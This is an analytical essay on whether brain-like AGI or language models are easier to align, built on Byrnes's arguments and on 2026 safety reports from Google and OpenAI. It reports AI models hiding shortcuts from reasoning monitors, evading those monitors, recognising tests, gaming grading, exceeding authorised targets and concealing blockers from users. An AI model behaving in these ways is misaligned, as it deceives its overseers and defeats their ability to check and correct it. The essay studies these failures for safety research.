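The case for publishing brain research, or for building a brain-like AGI, is stronger if such a system would be easier to align than a more capable language model. Byrnes thinks it would be much harder, while some people trying to build one expect it to be easier. This table compares language models as of late 2026 with brain-like AGI as Byrnes describes it.

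| Criterion | Language model | Brain-like AGI | Which looks easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of motivation | Habits from human text, which reinforcement learning then adjusts | A reward function that programmers write | Language model |
| Readable reasoning | Much of it is in words, though the words can leave things out | A few labelled signals and a vast unlabelled world model | Language model, by a shrinking margin |
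| Learning after release | Usually none that lasts | Constant | Language model |
| Ease of testing | Developers can repeat a test on an identical copy | The system soon differs from the copy that passed | Language model |
| Size of the jump in ability | Fairly small steps between versions | Possibly from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years | Language model |
| Human precedent | Learns from people's words, but not in the way people learn | Learns as people do, and some people are kind | Brain-like AGI, if someone can copy the social drives |

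The criteria are not equally important. Most of Byrnes's case depends on the first.

### Imitation and ordinary decency

After its first stage of training, a language model outputs the text it predicts. *Foom & Doom 2* calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because brains have nothing like it. When Anna predicts what Ben will say next, her brain predicts a sound. To say the same thing herself, she has to send commands to her mouth and larynx, and the predicted sound doesn't contain those commands.

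Byrnes argues that people imitate each other because they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or be put off because someone they despise does it. A language model at this stage would imitate both skateboarders without wanting anything.

Suppose a brain-like AGI with no social drives watches a man queue for ice cream. It learns that queuing is possible, that the man gets ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. None of this makes it want to queue. If it already wanted ice cream, it would queue only if that looked like the best way to get some. Similarly, it could learn a great deal about kindness from millions of hours of video without becoming kind.

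A language model learns people's habits along with their abilities. People who write something kind are rarely preparing to betray the reader, so a model that imitates them usually stays kind too. Byrnes therefore agrees with most alignment researchers that the language models of 2025 were probably not hiding a ruthless plan.

He divides a newly trained model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal if the chance arose, and behaviour that is rude or incoherent. If the shares are 60%, 5% and 35%, developers can use human ratings to remove the rude and incoherent part. But raters can't distinguish lasting niceness from the temporary kind, so both grow in proportion, to about 92% and 8%. A brain-like AGI doesn't imitate text, so it would never start with that 60% of lasting niceness, and its reward function would have to produce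 all its good behaviour.

Byrnes argues that training on human ratings would be riskier for a brain-like AGI than it is for a language model. Ratings work for language models because developers train on them only lightly, often with a penalty for moving far from the original model. If developers train too hard, the model learns to produce text that the rating system wrongly scores highly, which may be harmless nonsense such as the word "bean" repeated over and over. A brain-like AGI would need much stronger reinforcement learning, because it would have no human habits to fall back on. Byrnes expects that flawed ratings would then produce a competent agent with a strange goal.

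### How much reinforcement learning matters

Byrnes estimates that imitation explains 99% of what language models do well. He supports this with a partly made-up example, in which a model tries to write a difficult proof:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Imitation of text | 0.1% |
| Ratings by people or other AIs | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

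One way to divide the credit is to count how many times each stage doubles the chance of success. Imitation raises it by a factor of 10⁴⁷, or about 156 doublings. The ratings add about three and the checkable problems about five. Imitation therefore accounts for about 156 of 164 doublings, or 95%, close to Byrnes's figure.

This measures ability reasonably well but is a poor guide to character. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of the cases where cheating would help. Just over three doublings of that rate would bring it to 90%. Reinforcement learning could supply a small part of a model's ability and still determine whether the model is honest. Byrnes has a similar worry. He expects training on checkable problems to increase the share of temporary niceness, because it rewards success by any means. He thinks developers could reduce this effect by fixing faulty tests, but he doesn't know whether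 they could eliminate it.

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of language-model training. Byrnes had cited several 2025 papers that play down its role, and the commenter doubted that they would stay relevant for long. The abilities of 2026 models strengthen this objection. That autumn, AI companies released proofs that no one had written before, so the models can't have copied them whole, although they may have combined steps that people had written.

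One prominent result from 2026 suggests that models' behaviour is improving, though it should be getting worse if reinforcement learning now matters more and also makes models ruthless. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

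The result shows that a model can become more capable and better behaved at the same time, but not that reinforcement learning is harmless. OpenAI credits the new model to "big bets" on imitation, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the alignment work may have offset damage from the other two. A score of 0% also doesn't rule out rare failures. If OpenAI ran 100 trials, for example, a model that fails 3% of the time would still score 0% about one time in twenty.

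### What Google and OpenAI found in late 2026

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AIs can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally weakened this check during one training run by penalizing the model's written reasoning for shortcuts.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed about 11 out of 100 shortcuts at first and about 46 out of 126 later.

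In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though the model and the run were both small and Google did not use them in a product. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A model might also be able to hide its reasoning without such an accident. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning than any model current in October. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability did not yet exist.

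Google's result also strengthens the worry that Byrnes's thought-dependent rewards could teach an AGI to think in ways its programmers can't detect. Programmers could keep his monitoring signals out of the reward function, but they couldn't keep out the signals that produce social rewards.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception". Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent make it much less common.

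The same document reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when OpenAI was testing it. It also reports that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). These findings make the improvement in behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose a model acts improperly in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of tests it recognises. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate will be 8.2%. If a later version recognises 80%, the measured rate will fall to 2.8%, although its real behaviour hasn't changed.

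eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the central difficulty as a model that does better on alignment tests while becoming harder to monitor. The improvement may still be real, and developers can check by comparing test results with records of ordinary use. But they will need methods that don't depend on what the model writes, as OpenAI concluded in September from its results for GPT-6 Astra.

Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon gave mixed results too. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in good results, but they have published far more evidence about how language models behave than anyone has about a working brain-like AGI.

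### Testing a system that keeps learning

Developers can restart a language model with exactly the same weights and test it in thousands of situations. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its tests, so even a morning of reading the news would leave it slightly different from the version that passed them.

A brain-like AGI would be hard to supervise because it would keep learning as it worked. Byrnes imagines one that has spent six months planning a new company, while a weaker, trusted AI checks one in a thousand of its decisions. Each decision would depend on what the AGI had learned over those months, so the supervisor would have to repeat much of the project to judge even one. The supervisor would also have to learn the same new ideas, which Byrnes fears could change its own motives. This would be less of a problem for checks on separate, simple jobs.

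Constant learning has one advantage. A language model's good behaviour in training may not carry over to situations it meets later. A brain-like AGI would keep receiving rewards after release, so its reward function could correct many mistakes as soon as the AGI made them. Byrnes lists two exceptions. The correction comes too late if the AGI does something irreversible, such as rewriting its reward function or building another AGI, and it never comes if the AGI deliberately avoids the experience that would prompt it, as people avoid an addictive drug.

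Testing is also easier when ability increases in small steps. OpenAI could compare GPT-6.2 Astra with a model it had released two months earlier, whereas the first impressive brain-like AGI might have no close predecessor. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If they are right, they can keep learning from weaker models, but otherwise much of their experience may not apply to the superintelligent system. Even a language model would lose most of its advantage in testing if it began to learn permanently on the job.

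### Why some people expect brain-like AGI to be easier

McCaleb points out that no one can reliably explain why current models make the decisions they do. He expects the brain's principles to lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". A programmer can already read Dileep George's cognitive maps state by state. If a larger system divided the world into objects and causes as people do, people inspecting it might find its plans easier to follow.

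But a system can think like a person without wanting what people want. Its reasoning might also be harder to read in practice than a language model's, because Byrnes's definition doesn't require it to write that reasoning out in English. McCaleb's argument therefore gives more reason to expect progress in inspecting these systems than to expect them to have good motives.

Even if a cortex has no goals of its own, as Jeff Hawkins believes, an artificial one would be useless until someone gave it goals. His view therefore doesn't settle whether brain-like AGI would be easier to align than a language model. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games. If a programmer set its reward permanently to zero, it would make random moves forever and never try to take over the world or fight for justice.

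The best argument that brain-like AGI would be easier to align is that the brain already contains some kind of solution. Adam Marblestone argues in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered two of the three main ingredients of learning systems, architectures and learning rules, but know much less about the third, training signals. The brain's training signals lead many people to care about each other. He suggests comparing the brain circuits of related species with different social instincts. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not be enough to steer a superintelligence.

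Byrnes also sees hope in programmers' ability to write an AGI's innate drives directly. Evolution shaped people's values in two steps, by selecting innate drives that then influenced what each person came to want, and programmers would skip the first step. Byrnes guesses that the human drives for compassion and for following norms would take only dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. No one has written this code yet, but reviewers could examine it line by line, unlike the billions of numbers in a language model. They would still have to predict what a superintelligence would learn from it.

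Human precedent may also favour language models more than the table suggests. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* argues that human values form by principles not very different from those of current deep learning. If so, good upbringing and good training data might work in similar ways. Byrnes would answer that children learn from an upbringing partly because innate drives make them care what others think. The dispute therefore depends on whether those drives are necessary. This question matters more for a brain-like project, which can't get good habits by imitating text.

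### Whether both routes lead to the same agent

Byrnes doubts that the present advantages of language models will last until AI becomes superintelligent. If the models continue to rely on imitation, he expects some other design to become superintelligent first. If developers take them beyond imitation, he expects the search for actions that work to displace their human habits. He expects a ruthless agent in either case unless someone finds a new alignment method.

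The commenter who raised the growing role of reinforcement learning also questioned this conclusion, because people pursue goals and invent things without becoming ruthless. A model that imitated how people learn, perhaps from records of long projects, might acquire their social instincts along with their inventiveness. It could then go beyond human knowledge while keeping human-like goals.

Byrnes repeated his doubts about continual learning, replying that a language model can imitate someone before or after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between. The commenter was more hopeful about the abilities of such a model, but expected developers to make it ruthless by accident unless they were very careful or very lucky.

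Even if Byrnes is right about where both routes lead, the starting point could matter. A language model that is mostly honest can help with safety research before its habits fade, and developers can try to preserve its good behaviour. They would have neither advantage with a brain-like AGI whose reward function was badly chosen.

Companies could test how quickly the good habits fade. They could give several copies of one model the same alignment training but different amounts of reinforcement learning, then measure how often each copy cheats on realistic work that doesn't look like a test. If cheating rose with each increase in reinforcement learning, the advantage of language models would probably be temporary. If it stayed flat while the models became much more capable, Byrnes's prediction for language models would look less likely, though a brain-like AGI would still need another source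 of good behaviour.
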